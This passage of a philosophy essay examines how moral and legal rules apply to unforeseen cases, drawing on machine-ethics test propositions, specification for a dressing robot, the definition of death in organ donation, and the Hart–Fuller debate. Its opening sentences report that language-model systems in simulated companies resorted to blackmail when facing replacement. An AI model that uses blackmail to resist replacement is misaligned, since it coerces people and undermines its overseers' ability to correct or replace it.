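There are also new candidates for agency. *Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies*, a conference abstract of April 2026, discusses language-model systems that resorted to blackmail in simulated companies when they faced replacement. It proposes treating such systems as agents for some governance purposes, while giving human safety priority. Gewirth's axioms don't settle whether this proposal is right.

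### Handing the facts to observation

An axiomatist may answer that she never intended to derive facts from logic. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) build this answer into their method, which they designed for machines, though people could use it too. Applying a moral principle to someone's plan yields a "test proposition", which must be true for the plan to be ethical. Observation has to show whether it is true.

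In their main example, *a* sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one. Let C₁(a) mean that *a* would like an item on display, C₂(a) that *a* can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that *a* will steal it. The plan is

C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

where the arrow means that *a* takes the two conditions to justify the act. Kim and colleagues use a principle descended from Kant, on which a person's reasons must still hold up if everyone who has the same reasons acts in the same way. The test proposition is

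◇ₐ P( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". So *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt this plan while she still wants the watch, takes it and gets away with it. She can't, because if everyone did this, shops would lock up their watches. How shopkeepers would react is an empirical question, which one could answer by asking them.

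The other examples work similarly. An ambulance driver who uses his siren on every trip fails the test if other drivers would then ignore sirens. Pulling out into traffic without waiting for a gap is wrong where nobody expects it, because it causes accidents, but it may be acceptable where drivers expect it and make room. The same principle gives different verdicts because local habits differ. This explains how rules and facts can each contribute to a verdict, and why a survey of what people do can matter to ethics without settling it.

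Someone has to describe an act before anyone can test it. Suppose a man takes a watch from a shop to wear at a job interview and puts it back the same evening. Shopkeepers can tell us what they would do if everybody did this, but not whether it is stealing. Kim and colleagues have a good reply, which is that the test doesn't need the word "stealing". Even if we describe the plan as taking a watch and returning it later, it fails the test, because shops would lock up their watches if everybody did it.

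The reply doesn't always work, because some plans pass under one description and fail under another. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, an earlier version of the approach, Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss and the traffic is heavy. Under that description his plan passes, because few drivers are ever in exactly this position and all of them could use a siren without much effect. If his plan is to use the siren whenever it is really important to be on time, it fails. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true to the driver's reasons. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide what his reasons were and whether, for example, collecting his children from day care is "really important" in the sense he had in mind.

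They also have a principle of autonomy, which forbids a person to interfere with other people's ethical plans. Hooker and Kim leave "interference" unanalysed, as "clear enough for practical purposes". The later paper improves on this by testing whether both people could carry out their plans. Suppose the man with the failing memory decided to visit his daughter on Sunday and then forgot. His phone would have reminded him and he would have gone, but someone deletes the reminder. For Kim and colleagues, a plan rests on reasons that the agent consciously adopts. He did adopt them but no longer has them in mind, so it is unclear whether he still had a plan to interfere with. Neither more facts about his week nor the modal logic will settle this. The division of labour therefore shows where the matching problem lies but doesn't solve it. Matching is a third task that comes before the test, and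 the method gives no instructions for it.

### Making rules more specific

Another way to improve a rule is to start with a rough version and narrow it as problems come up. The American philosopher Henry Richardson worked out this idea in 1990 and called it specification. He was dissatisfied with two familiar accounts of moral reasoning. In one, people deduce a verdict from a fixed rule, which fails when rules conflict. In the other, they weigh the rules by intuition and can't explain why one outweighs another.

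To specify a norm is to add clauses on who, what, when, where, how or why, so that the new norm covers only cases that the old one covered. The additions must be relevant to the original norm. For example, suppose a passer-by can save a child from a burning car only by dislocating her shoulder, and he has rules against injuring people and against abandoning them to die. He could specify the first rule as "if an act injures someone, and is not the only way to save her life, it is wrong". The rules then no longer conflict in this case, and he hasn't had to weigh them against each other.

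He could also have chosen "and she would not have agreed to it", or "and does more harm than it prevents". All three versions let him rescue the child, but they differ in other cases. If a patient refuses a leg amputation and will die without it, a surgeon who operates anyway breaks only the version about agreement. Richardson argued that a person should choose the version that best fits the rest of what she accepts. This gives her a basis for defending her choice, though two reasonable people with different commitments may end up with different rules.

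All three versions still contain "injures". Specification is useful for removing conflicts and stating exceptions, which people often mistake for problems of meaning. It doesn't settle whether wiping a phone is an injury unless someone adds a clause about wiping phones.

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) turned Richardson's idea into a five-stage procedure, using a robot that helps people get dressed at home as their example. Working with users, carers, lawyers and engineers, they first choose general principles, such as privacy and autonomy. They connect these to what the robot can do and write simple rules. Next, they look for ways each rule might harm someone, identify conflicts between principles, and add "unless" clauses to deal with them. Then they check the longer rule for new problems and repeat the last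 steps.

One rule begins as an instruction for a robot to open the curtains when the user asks. This respects her autonomy but may expose her to the neighbours, so a second version adds "unless the user is undressed", in which case the robot refuses and explains why. The refusal might upset her badly, so a third version has the robot open the curtains after all if she is "highly distressed".

Each clause settles a conflict, and a carer could probably follow the final rule easily, but each also adds a word that the robot must match to the situation. Townsend and colleagues want their rules to respect cultural norms, and a woman who covers her hair in front of strangers may regard herself as undressed without her headscarf. The designers could settle her case by listing the garments that count. They could also set a threshold for distress, since the robot has cameras and the user wears a watch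 that monitors her body. But the distress clause would still lack a condition the designers intended, which is that the distress must be about the robot's refusal. Suppose she asks the robot to open the curtains while she is undressed, then slips and hurts herself. She is clearly undressed and in great distress, so under the rule as written the robot opens the curtains while she lies naked on the floor.

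They could add that as well, and the procedure allows for it. Townsend and colleagues say openly that specification is never complete, and that a rule with every exception built in would be too long to learn or use. They recommend stopping when further clauses would no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule. They also deny that applying a rule is ever mechanical. Theirs is therefore a modest kind of axiomatism, which promises rules that are good enough for a dressing robot. (Some logic programs fill the remaining gaps with precedents instead of more clauses.)

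### One rule revised: taking organs only from the dead

Transplant surgeons accept the dead donor rule, which allows them to take vital organs, such as the heart, only from the dead. In the form used so far, the rule is that if an act removes a vital organ from someone who is not dead, it is wrong. The consequent is about as firm as any in medical ethics, and nearly all the trouble with the rule over several decades has come from the word "dead".

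Until the mid-twentieth century, people had little difficulty applying the word "dead", though they sometimes made mistakes. A person whose brain stopped working stopped breathing, and his heart stopped within minutes. In the 1950s, hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators widely. The heart produces its own rhythm and can keep beating as long as it gets oxygen, so a patient on a ventilator could have a warm body and a pulse even though his brain had been destroyed. In 1959 two French neurologists, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described 23 patients in this condition, which they called *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

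Doctors could know everything about these patients' condition, and speak fluent French or English, and still not know whether to call them dead. The old use of "dead" assumed that brain, breath and heartbeat fail together, just as the old use of "mother" assumed that one woman filled all the roles. This is a much better example of open texture than a cat that grows to a gigantic size, because it really happened and people had to decide what to do.

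**The Harvard report.** In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, set out "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death". The patient had to be unresponsive, with no movement, breathing or reflexes. Doctors had to rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs as causes and repeat the tests after 24 hours. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the result. The committee wanted the change because such patients were a burden on families and hospitals, and because outdated criteria for death could cause controversy about obtaining organs. Surgeons in Cape Town had transplanted a human heart for the first time eight months earlier.

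The report gave doctors a usable procedure for the patients whom Mollaret and Goulon had described, but the term "irreversible coma" in its title created a new doubt. The term sounds like a condition of living people, and it seems to fit a patient who will never wake up but breathes without help. Such a patient would not be dead by the committee's tests, though the title suggested otherwise. The committee also did not explain why losing the brain amounts to dying, rather than being a good reason to stop treatment. American states began to pass different laws, so a person could in principle be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

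In 1981 a US presidential commission addressed much of the uncertainty about who counts as dead by recommending the Uniform Determination of Death Act as a model for every state. Under the Act, a person is dead if he has sustained either irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must follow accepted medical standards in deciding whether this has happened. A patient who will never wake but breathes on her own is clearly alive under this definition, because her brain stem is working, while a patient on a ventilator who has irreversibly lost all brain function is clearly dead. Every state came to recognise death by the loss of brain function in some form, and doctors have applied the standard to many thousands of people.

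An axiomatist can fairly call the definition of death a success. Ventilators had made it unclear whether a whole class of patients were alive or dead, and a definition of a few lines removed most of that doubt. The disputes since then have been about the terms "all functions" and "irreversible".

**Remaining brain function.** In many patients found brain-dead by the standard bedside tests, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, still releases a hormone that helps control the body's water balance. The tests don't check for this. The best-known case is Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old girl whom doctors in California declared dead in December 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds. She remained on a ventilator there until 2018 and entered puberty, which also depends on the hypothalamus.

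Read literally, the Uniform Determination of Death Act implies that someone whose brain still controls the body's water is not dead by the second criterion, because that criterion requires the loss of all brain functions. This is therefore not a borderline case that counts against the axiomatist. Many doctors don't accept the result. In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies issued a joint guideline that allows doctors to declare brain death even when hormonal functions like this one remain. Defenders of the practice appeal to the Act's clause about accepted medical standards. Their opponents reply that a clause about how to test for a condition cannot change what the condition is. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, tried to revise the Act but suspended the work in September 2023 because the people involved could not agree.

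The main problem is that the definition is broader than the practice it was meant to describe. Canadian doctors removed this mismatch in a guideline of the same year. They defined death as the permanent loss of brain function, meaning the capacity for consciousness and all functions of the brain stem, including the capacity to breathe, and stated that remaining hormone release does not matter. This removes the doubt about the hypothalamus, though a critic may still disagree with where the definition draws the line.

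The other dispute began with donors whose hearts have stopped. Once the family and doctors have decided to withdraw life support and the heart has stopped, the team waits a few minutes, often five, before a doctor declares death. Surgeons must then work quickly, because organs deteriorate without blood. Someone could perhaps still restart the heart at this point, so whether its stopping is "irreversible" depends on whether the word means that nobody could reverse it or that nobody is going to. Hardly anyone needed to distinguish these meanings until there was a reason to act within minutes. The 2023 joint guideline uses "permanent" for brain death, meaning that the function will not return by itself and nobody will try to restore it. Many people say the same about donors' hearts. Choosing one of the two meanings removes the ambiguity.

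But a newer technique makes even "permanent" hard to apply. In normothermic regional perfusion, the team declares death after the heart has stopped, closes off the arteries to the head, and then pumps warm, oxygenated blood through the rest of the donor's body. In one version, the heart starts beating again inside the chest. Supporters say the donor stays dead because no blood reaches the brain and nobody is trying to revive him. The American College of Physicians called for a pause in 2021, and objectors still argue that a team that restarts circulation undoes its own basis for declaring death. They add that closing the arteries is what ensures that the brain dies.

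The Act refers to the end of circulation in a person, but its wording doesn't settle whether circulation has ended if it returns everywhere except the head. When the Act was written, there was no reason to consider that case. A definition of baldness by number of hairs has the same problem when applied to a man with two heads. The Canadian definition does better because it makes death depend only on the brain. People must still decide how much blood could leak past the clamps before the loss of brain function stops being permanent, though they can at least partly measure this.

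Some recent scandals concern how carefully staff observed patients rather than how death is defined. In July 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on 351 cases, handled by one organ procurement organisation, in which people had authorised a donation that did not go ahead. It found that at least 28 of the patients may not have been dead when procurement began. If so, staff missed or ignored signs of life under any of the definitions, and revising the definition would not have helped those patients.

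### What the revisions support

The critic predicted that new cases would defeat each definition, and to some extent they did. Nobody in 1968 or 1981 anticipated regional perfusion, so even careful drafting could not have covered it. She can also point out that nobody deduced any of these definitions from anything. The Harvard committee said openly that it had organs and hospital beds in mind. The facts about the ventilated patient were the same before and after its report, and people with other purposes could have drawn the line somewhere else, as some still want to do. In a New York Times essay in July 2025, three physicians proposed extending brain death to irreversibly comatose patients on life support, partly because donor organs are so scarce.

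This last proposal suggests that some arguments about the word "dead" are really about the rule. The physician Robert Truog and the bioethicist Franklin Miller argued in 2008 that many donors are not dead, and that surgeons may take their organs anyway if the donors agreed and are already beyond help. Truog and Miller would drop the dead donor rule without redefining "dead". As with people who say that the diary boy "wasn't really hurt", one could ask the three physicians whether they would still call the comatose patient dead if no patient needed an organ. If not, they probably want an exception to the rule, and arguing for one would be clearer.

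Still, not every dispute supports the critic. The dispute over the hypothalamus is mostly about a definition whose result doctors don't like, and the one over "irreversible" began with an ambiguity that a drafter could remove in a sentence. Of the doubts that followed the 1981 Act, only the one about restarted circulation looks much like open texture. The doubts have also narrowed since 1960, when people could not say whether a whole class of patients on ventilators was dead, and now concern a hormone and the few minutes after a heart stops.

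The record therefore supports the axiomatist's claim that definitions can settle most of the cases people actually meet, but it counts against expecting a final definition or expecting the axioms to supply one. For example, a surgeon who fully accepts the dead donor rule and has memorised the 1981 Act still cannot tell from them whether she may operate on a donor whose heart is beating again.

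## Hart and Fuller on settled and disputed applications of a rule

Judges often have to apply a rule to a case its drafters never considered, and unlike philosophers they cannot leave it undecided. The best-known debate about how they do this began with a lecture Hart gave at Harvard in 1957. Hart was a legal positivist, so he held that what the law is and what it ought to be are separate questions. Lon Fuller, a Harvard professor who thought the two were harder to separate, published a reply alongside Hart's text in 1958. Much of their argument was about Nazi law, but it also included what Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls the most famous hypothetical in the common law world.

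### Core and penumbra

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) considered a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but he asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that people can guide one another with general words only if those words have standard instances that nobody doubts. A word like "vehicle" therefore has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. A bicycle, for example, carries a person as a car does, but it is light and quiet and has no engine.

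Hart wanted to answer the American legal realists of the 1930s, some of whom had concluded from hard cases that rules barely constrain judges. He thought they had paid too much attention to the penumbra. Schauer imagines someone who drives to the park for a family picnic, sees the sign and turns round. He has followed the rule without difficulty, and no court ever hears about him.

A judge cannot decide a case in the penumbra by deduction alone. If bicycles are vehicles, the rule keeps them out, but Hart wrote that "logic is silent on how to classify particulars". The judge has to supply the equivalent of line 3 in the argument about the diary. People sometimes describe the fault that lawyers call formalism as being too logical, and Hart thought this description was wrong. A formalist might take three normal features of cars, that they run on land, can carry a person and propel themselves,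 and treat them as the definition of "vehicle" in every context. Logic does not require him to choose those features, but once he does, he has to ban a child's electric car and admit bicycles.

Hart cited *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) in a footnote, and Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from it. A court had convicted McBoyle of transporting a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, under a 1919 statute against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The statute defined motor vehicles to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, so the lawyers argued over whether it was a "vehicle". The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that people can use "vehicle" for something that flies, but said that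 in everyday speech the word calls to mind something that moves on land. He thought a criminal statute should give fair warning in words that ordinary people understand. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945.

Hart did not think such decisions were blind. A judge may adopt a word's ordinary meaning because it is fairer to the accused, and Hart counted that as a social policy, though possibly a bad one.

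Lawyers also have general rules for reading statutes, called canons of interpretation. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart argued that canons can reduce doubt but never remove it, because they are also rules that contain general words. Under one canon, for example, a general phrase that follows a list covers only things of the same kind as the listed items. The list in McBoyle's statute consisted of cars, trucks and motorcycles. An aeroplane is of the same kind if the kind is machines with engines that carry people, but not if it is machines that use roads. A judge applying the canon still has to choose between these descriptions, much as we would expect from Kant's regress.

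### Two ways of teaching a boy to take off his hat

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* also compares two fathers teaching their sons how to behave in church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat and says, "Look: this is the right way to behave on such occasions." The second boy may wonder whether he must use the same hand as his father, take the hat off slowly, or put it under the seat. He can answer most of these questions only because he already knows something about churches and about what adults think important.

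The first boy can face these problems too, although he seems only to have to recognise a hat. If he arrives in a coat with a hood, he has to consider whether a hood is enough like a hat in the ways that matter here, just as the other boy has to reason from his father's example. Hart concluded that beyond the plain cases a rule works much as an example does. Its words still narrow the question more than an example would. The first boy knows that it doesn't matter which hand he uses, because his father's rule was only about taking off the hat.

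### Why lawmakers cannot settle everything in advance

Hart thought that nobody should want a rule so detailed that it settled every case in advance. He argued that because we are "men, not gods", lawmakers do not know what combinations of facts will arise, and partly for this reason their aims are unsettled.

Suppose the council that wrote the park rule was thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and decided that quiet in the park mattered more than the convenience of drivers. Then a child arrives in an electric toy car. The council never considered whether quiet matters more than a child's fun, so even a perfect record of what the councillors wanted might not contain an answer. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, points out that one could still ask what they would have said if they had thought of the toy car. Hart did not suggest this. In his account, whoever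 decides the case has to weigh the competing interests, which makes the aim of the rule more definite.

Hart counted some openness as an advantage. If the council defined a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, that would settle the case of the toy car, but it would also keep out a woman in a motorised wheelchair, whom nobody wanted to exclude. Hart described lawmakers who fix a definition in advance like this as settling issues "in the dark". If they leave the word less rigid, someone can decide about wheelchairs after seeing what is at stake.

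Hart did not want every rule to be open. People need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and he thought every legal system compromises between this need and the need to leave some issues for later. The right compromise depends on the kind of conduct. A fairly definite rule against killing works because very few other facts about a killing change our view of it, and those few, such as self-defence, are easy to list as exceptions. What counts as careless depends more on the circumstances. It is usually sensible for a driver to stop, look and listen at a crossing, but not when the passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. The law therefore requires "reasonable care" and leaves courts to decide afterwards what that involved.

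### What Hart meant by discretion

If neither the words of a rule nor general agreement settles a case, the judge must choose. Hart called this freedom discretion. He didn't mean that a judge may do as she likes, because she has to defend her choice by showing that the new case resembles the plain ones closely enough and in relevant ways. Nor did he think that she has discretion about whether cars are vehicles. But two judges could both reason well about roller skates and reach different verdicts, and neither would have misread the rule. (Ronald Dworkin later argued that even such cases have right answers.)

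A judge can use discretion intelligently, in light of a purpose, and still do evil. Hart gave the example of a Nazi judge who sentences someone for criticising the regime and chooses the sentence that would best frighten the prisoner's family and friends. Hart used the example to defend the separation of law and morals, but it also matters for any theory on which people should settle doubtful cases by asking what a rule is for, because such a theory still needs some way of judging that purpose.

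Discretion also seems unfair to the people whose cases come first. Pomona College's teaching notes, *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, describe Peter, who runs a rickshaw business through the park. If the judge has to make new law to decide that rickshaws are vehicles, she fines Peter for something that was not clearly illegal when he did it. Hart himself thought that punishing people under retrospective laws had a serious drawback. A court can reduce the problem by acquitting defendants in doubtful criminal cases, as the Supreme Court did with McBoyle. That won't help in a lawsuit over an unclear contract, since one side has to lose.

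### Fuller's truck and sleeper

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, mainly attacked Hart's account of the core. He thought judges need to know what a rule is for even when its application looks obvious, and that in easy cases we use the purpose without noticing. We can tell at once that the park rule keeps out a noisy car, but only because a noisy car would defeat any purpose the rule might plausibly have, such as quiet or the safety of people walking there.

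In one of Fuller's two main counterexamples, some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents find it ugly and appeal to the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra. It seems to be in the core by the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", yet a parked memorial makes no noise and won't run anyone over.

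In the other, a statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station, and the police bring two men to court. One is a passenger who was waiting for a late train at three in the morning, sitting upright on a bench and snoring gently. The other had brought a blanket and a pillow and settled down for the night, but an officer arrested him before he fell asleep. The statute is obviously meant to stop people from using the station as a bedroom. Fuller suggested that a judge who fined the man with the pillow and released the passenger might be faithful to the law, even though only the passenger had slept.

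A judge who releases the passenger makes an exception for someone the words cover, and few people will complain. But if she fines the other man, she punishes someone who had not broken the statute as most people would read it. Holmes's demand for fair warning counts against the fine, however well it serves the statute's purpose. Fuller proposed reading "sleep" as something like spreading oneself out to spend the night, but a traveller who saw a "No sleeping" sign could hardly have guessed that.

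Fuller also gave an unfinished sentence, "All improvements must be promptly reported to...", to show that a word may have almost no meaning until we know its purpose. If the report goes to the head nurse, the improvements are probably in patients' health. If it goes to the town planning authority, they are probably new buildings. A defender of Hart could reply that we need the rest of the sentence only to know which sense of "improvement" is meant. Fuller anticipated this reply with another example. If the report goes to a committee on relations with the parents of schoolchildren, we know the general setting is education, but we still have to ask what the rule could be for to work out that it concerns pupils getting better at their work and not teachers getting better at theirs. Fuller was right about this sentence, but it doesn't follow that we need to know the purpose of a sign in a station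 before we can tell that a snoring man is asleep.

A rule's purpose can help decide cases in the penumbra, and Hart never denied this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind his tractor. It was an offence to use a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on a road. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, partly because the regulations were meant to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage a road whatever is on top of them. If a different statute had taxed vehicles, the same court could sensibly have decided that the coop was not one. The judges and magistrates all knew English equally well, so a dictionary would not have settled their disagreement.

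### Whether words apply and whether to follow them

Fifty years after the debate, Schauer argued that Hart and Fuller had treated two separate questions as one. The first is whether the words of a rule plainly apply to some cases, regardless of the rule's purpose. The second is whether a legal system should follow the words when they lead to a foolish result.

Schauer thought that Fuller was wrong about the meaning of words and that Fuller's own examples showed it. Suppose the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial. Nobody would use the rule against vehicles to stop them. The truck is a problem for Hart only because a truck, unlike a poppy, is a vehicle, and we know this before we ask what the rule is for. Schauer added that if words had meaning only in particular contexts, people could not understand sentences they had never heard before. As an American lawyer, he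 can understand more of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than of a French law on free expression, a subject he knows a good deal about.

The truck is still an awkward example. Some people would say that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, because it can't carry anyone. If so, the rule's words don't conflict with its purpose. Schauer therefore preferred the example of the sleeping passenger. The passenger was physiologically asleep, and someone can think the judge should release him without denying that he was. The check for telling an exception from a doubt about meaning also works here, since nobody would hesitate to say the passenger was sleeping if he had snored in the same way at home.

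Legal systems differ on whether to follow a rule's literal words, and even a single system can be inconsistent. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), officers who had arrested a mail carrier were charged under a federal statute that made it a crime to obstruct the mail. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply to them. But in *United States v. Locke* (1985), the same court literally enforced a statutory deadline to file papers "prior to December 31", although Congress had probably meant to include the last day of the year.

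It can be reasonable to follow a rule's wording even when the result is foolish. A park keeper who may admit any vehicle that does not defeat the rule's purpose will let in the memorial truck, but he may also abuse that discretion to let in his friends. Schauer described occasional bad results as something we accept in exchange for not letting judges, officials and police officers change a rule whenever they think they can improve it. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often following the wording would lead to bad results, compared with how often the officials' own judgment would.

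By 1983 Hart had accepted that a legal system could use purpose or intention, not only ordinary language, to mark off the core of a rule. As Schauer interprets them, he and Fuller then still disagreed about whether a system must do this to count as law. Schauer sided with Hart, and cases like *Locke* support him, since a court that enforces a badly worded deadline is still applying law. Fuller may have been better at describing what American judges often do. (Psychologists have since tested how people apply versions of the park rule.)

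### Whether Hart meant what Waismann meant

Hart credited Waismann in a note, but his hard cases were bicycles and roller skates, which any councillor could easily have foreseen, rather than anything as strange as Waismann's gigantic cat. Bix concludes that Hart and Waismann were writing about different things, though he sees a connection. If a very careful drafter listed dozens of objects and said which of them were vehicles, the cases her list failed to settle would be stranger, and more like Waismann's.

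Bix also denies that Hart proved from the nature of language that judges must have discretion. Hart admitted that judges could freeze the meaning of "vehicle" by picking a few features and sticking to them, but he objected on policy grounds, arguing that the results would be bad. Bix's reading explains why Hart spent so long on the drawbacks of formalism, which would hardly matter if formalism were impossible. However, if Waismann was right, judges can reduce their discretion but not eliminate it, because even the frozen definition could fail to settle a strange enough case.

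Hart's own statements do not settle what he meant by open texture. Thornton quotes a 1991 letter in which Hart told Bix that it was a feature of any language with general terms for classifying things, not only of the language of statutes. But in 1988 Hart had spoken of the open-textured character of legal rules, and a section of *The Concept of Law* is titled "The Open Texture of Law". Thornton argues that Hart was mostly describing ordinary vagueness, and partly blames Kneale's translation. "Porosity of concepts" could only refer to concepts, but "open texture" does not mention them, so lawyers could apply it to rules, whole fields of law and even the British constitution.

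Timothy Endicott, a philosopher of law, doubts that lawyers need the idea of open texture. In a passage from *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that Thornton quotes, he calls an expression vague if it has actual or possible borderline cases. This definition removes Waismann's distinction between vagueness and open texture. Endicott thinks this does no harm, because nobody has shown that the distinction matters to legal theory and the law already contains a great deal of actual vagueness. Thornton finds the dismissal hasty but is inclined to agree with the conclusion.

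Endicott makes a good point that by the time a case reaches a court, the possible doubt has become an actual one, and the judge must deal with it in much the same way whether or not anybody could have foreseen it. The distinction matters more to people who write rules. A council worried about bicycles can mention them in its rule today, but nobody drafting a definition of death in 1930 could have mentioned brain-dead patients on ventilators.

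### Moral rules without a legislature or a court

Much of Hart's account also fits moral rules. "Injure" has a core, which includes broken arms, and a penumbra, which includes the wiped phone. A philosopher who thinks only about wiped phones may come to doubt that the injury rule guides anyone, as the realists did with legal rules. The woman who breaks an attacker's wrist needs an exception to the rule, as Fuller's snoring passenger does. The two handicaps of lawmakers also affect people who follow moral rules. People who learned that it is wrong to injure others never had to decide whether they cared only about bodies or also about anything that serves as a memory, so they may have no earlier intention to recall when they try to remember what they meant by the rule.

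But nobody enacted the injury rule. It has no official wording, so a person who finds "injure" unhelpful may restate the rule in terms of harm without usurping anyone's authority. It also has no drafters whose purpose she could look up. If Fuller is right that purpose matters, she has to ask what people use the concept of injury for, and they may use it for several things.

Morality has no legislature, which also weakens the case for following the words of a rule to a foolish result. A judge may enforce a badly worded deadline because Congress, not the judge, has the right to change it, but a private person has no such reason. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart gives the example of someone who has promised to visit a friend and finds that keeping the promise would mean neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. People generally accept this as a good enough reason not to go. Hart denies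 that the promise was therefore never binding, since "a rule that ends with the word 'unless...' is still a rule". Schauer's objection that a rule need not be open to new exceptions has less force in morality than in law, though people sometimes have reason not to trust themselves to make exceptions. For example, someone who has resolved never to drive after drinking should not consider, after a night of drinking, whether one short trip would defeat the purpose of the resolution.

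Hart's picture of discretion suits morality better than law in one respect. Hart says that "we" frame a rule, meet a case we had not foreseen, and then make our aim more definite. Bix objects to this repeated "we" because in most legal systems one group of people makes the rules and another applies them. But a person who accepts a moral rule usually has to apply it herself. When she decides that wiping the phone was an injury, she may be working out what she cares about, as the council would if it met again to discuss toy cars.

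However, her decision does not bind anybody else. Hart compared law to a game with an official scorer. Before there is a scorer, the players keep the score themselves, and each honest statement of the score is an attempt to apply the scoring rule. Once there is a scorer, his rulings are final, but he can still be wrong, for instance if he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved. Hart contrasted this with a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which there would be nothing for the scorer to get right.

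People who disagree about how to apply a moral rule have no scorer whose ruling ends the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the rule of law requires tribunals because reasonable people who share a language will disagree about how to apply a statute. After the appeal court's decision, an English farmer could know that his chicken coop needed proper tyres. No comparable decision can settle for everyone whether wiping the phone was an injury, though usage may gradually settle it as people come to speak one way or the other. Some groups do appoint a scorer, such as a religious court or a hospital's ethics committee, and its rulings may bind their members. But a member who obeys a ruling can still sensibly ask whether it was correct, while a player of scorer's discretion who asked this would be confused about the game.

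Moral disputes can also end without anyone deciding whether the disputed word applies. A criminal court can convict the man who wiped the phone only if his act fits the charge, but his neighbours can condemn him without deciding whether he injured anyone.

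## Grasping the point of a moral concept

Someone deciding whether the man who wiped the phone injured its owner has no official ruling to consult, and Kant's regress implies that she cannot decide by rules alone. Several philosophers nevertheless think she may know the answer. In their view, people who have mastered a word like "injure" can apply it correctly to new cases because they understand what the concept is for, or because experience has trained them to notice what matters, though they could not write this knowledge down as a list of features.

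### Aristotle on equity and perception

In Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described equity as the correction of a law where its generality makes it go wrong. He argued that laws have to use general terms, but on some subjects no general statement is right about every case. He attributed this to the subject, not the lawmaker. In such a case, he thought, a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known about it. Aristotle compared equity to the lead rulers that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

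Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law that punishes wounding with iron. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring is guilty by the letter of this law but not in equity. Aristotle remarked that a lifetime would be too short to list all the sizes and kinds of iron that lawmakers might have in mind.

A good-tempered person gets angry with the right people, to the right degree and for the right length of time. In Book II, chapter 9, Aristotle thought it was hard to state how far someone can stray from this before he deserves blame, because the answer depends on the particular facts. His remark that "judgment depends on perception" comes from this chapter, in the translation quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*.

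The ring is plainly iron, so the judge who lets the man off is making an exception. How much anger is too much is a question of degree, like how many grains make a heap. Neither passage, then, is quite about open texture. But if people can see that an outburst went too far without deriving this from a general statement, perhaps they can also see in the same way that a word fits a case.

### Kovesi on tables and murders

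The philosopher Julius Kovesi developed the idea about purpose in *Moral Notions* (1967, reissued 2004), which distinguishes between the material and formal elements of a concept. The material elements of "table" are all the features in which tables can differ and still be tables, such as shape, material and number of legs. The formal element is whatever explains why we use the word for all these things and not for others. For tables, the explanation is that people want a flat surface at a convenient height for writing and putting down cups while they sit. *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy*, a short article from the Australian ethics association AAPAE, paraphrases the formal element as "the reason why we have the concept".

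Actions also have both elements. A murderer can stab his victim, poison him or push him off a cliff. Kovesi thought these are all murder because someone intentionally takes an innocent person's life for personal gain or satisfaction. As a definition this is too narrow, since most people would also call it murder if a fanatic killed a stranger for a cause and gained nothing. Kovesi admitted that it is difficult to state the formal element of "murder" once and for all, but his theory requires only that people grasp it.

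Kovesi argued that no list of material elements implies that something is a table. If we define a table as anything with four legs, a flat top and a certain height, we include some benches and exclude a tabletop hung from the ceiling on chains. We could improve the list, but people will keep inventing new ways to make tables, just as they keep inventing new ways to commit murder. Kovesi contrasted "table" with "rectangular", which depends only on the angles of a four-sided figure, and "yellow", which depends on a single visible quality.

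R. M. Hare, who had taught Kovesi at Oxford, thought that facts alone never imply a moral judgment, and that this gap between facts and judgment was a special feature of evaluation. Kovesi replied that the same gap exists between "it has four legs and a flat top" and "it is a table", which nobody regards as a moral judgment.

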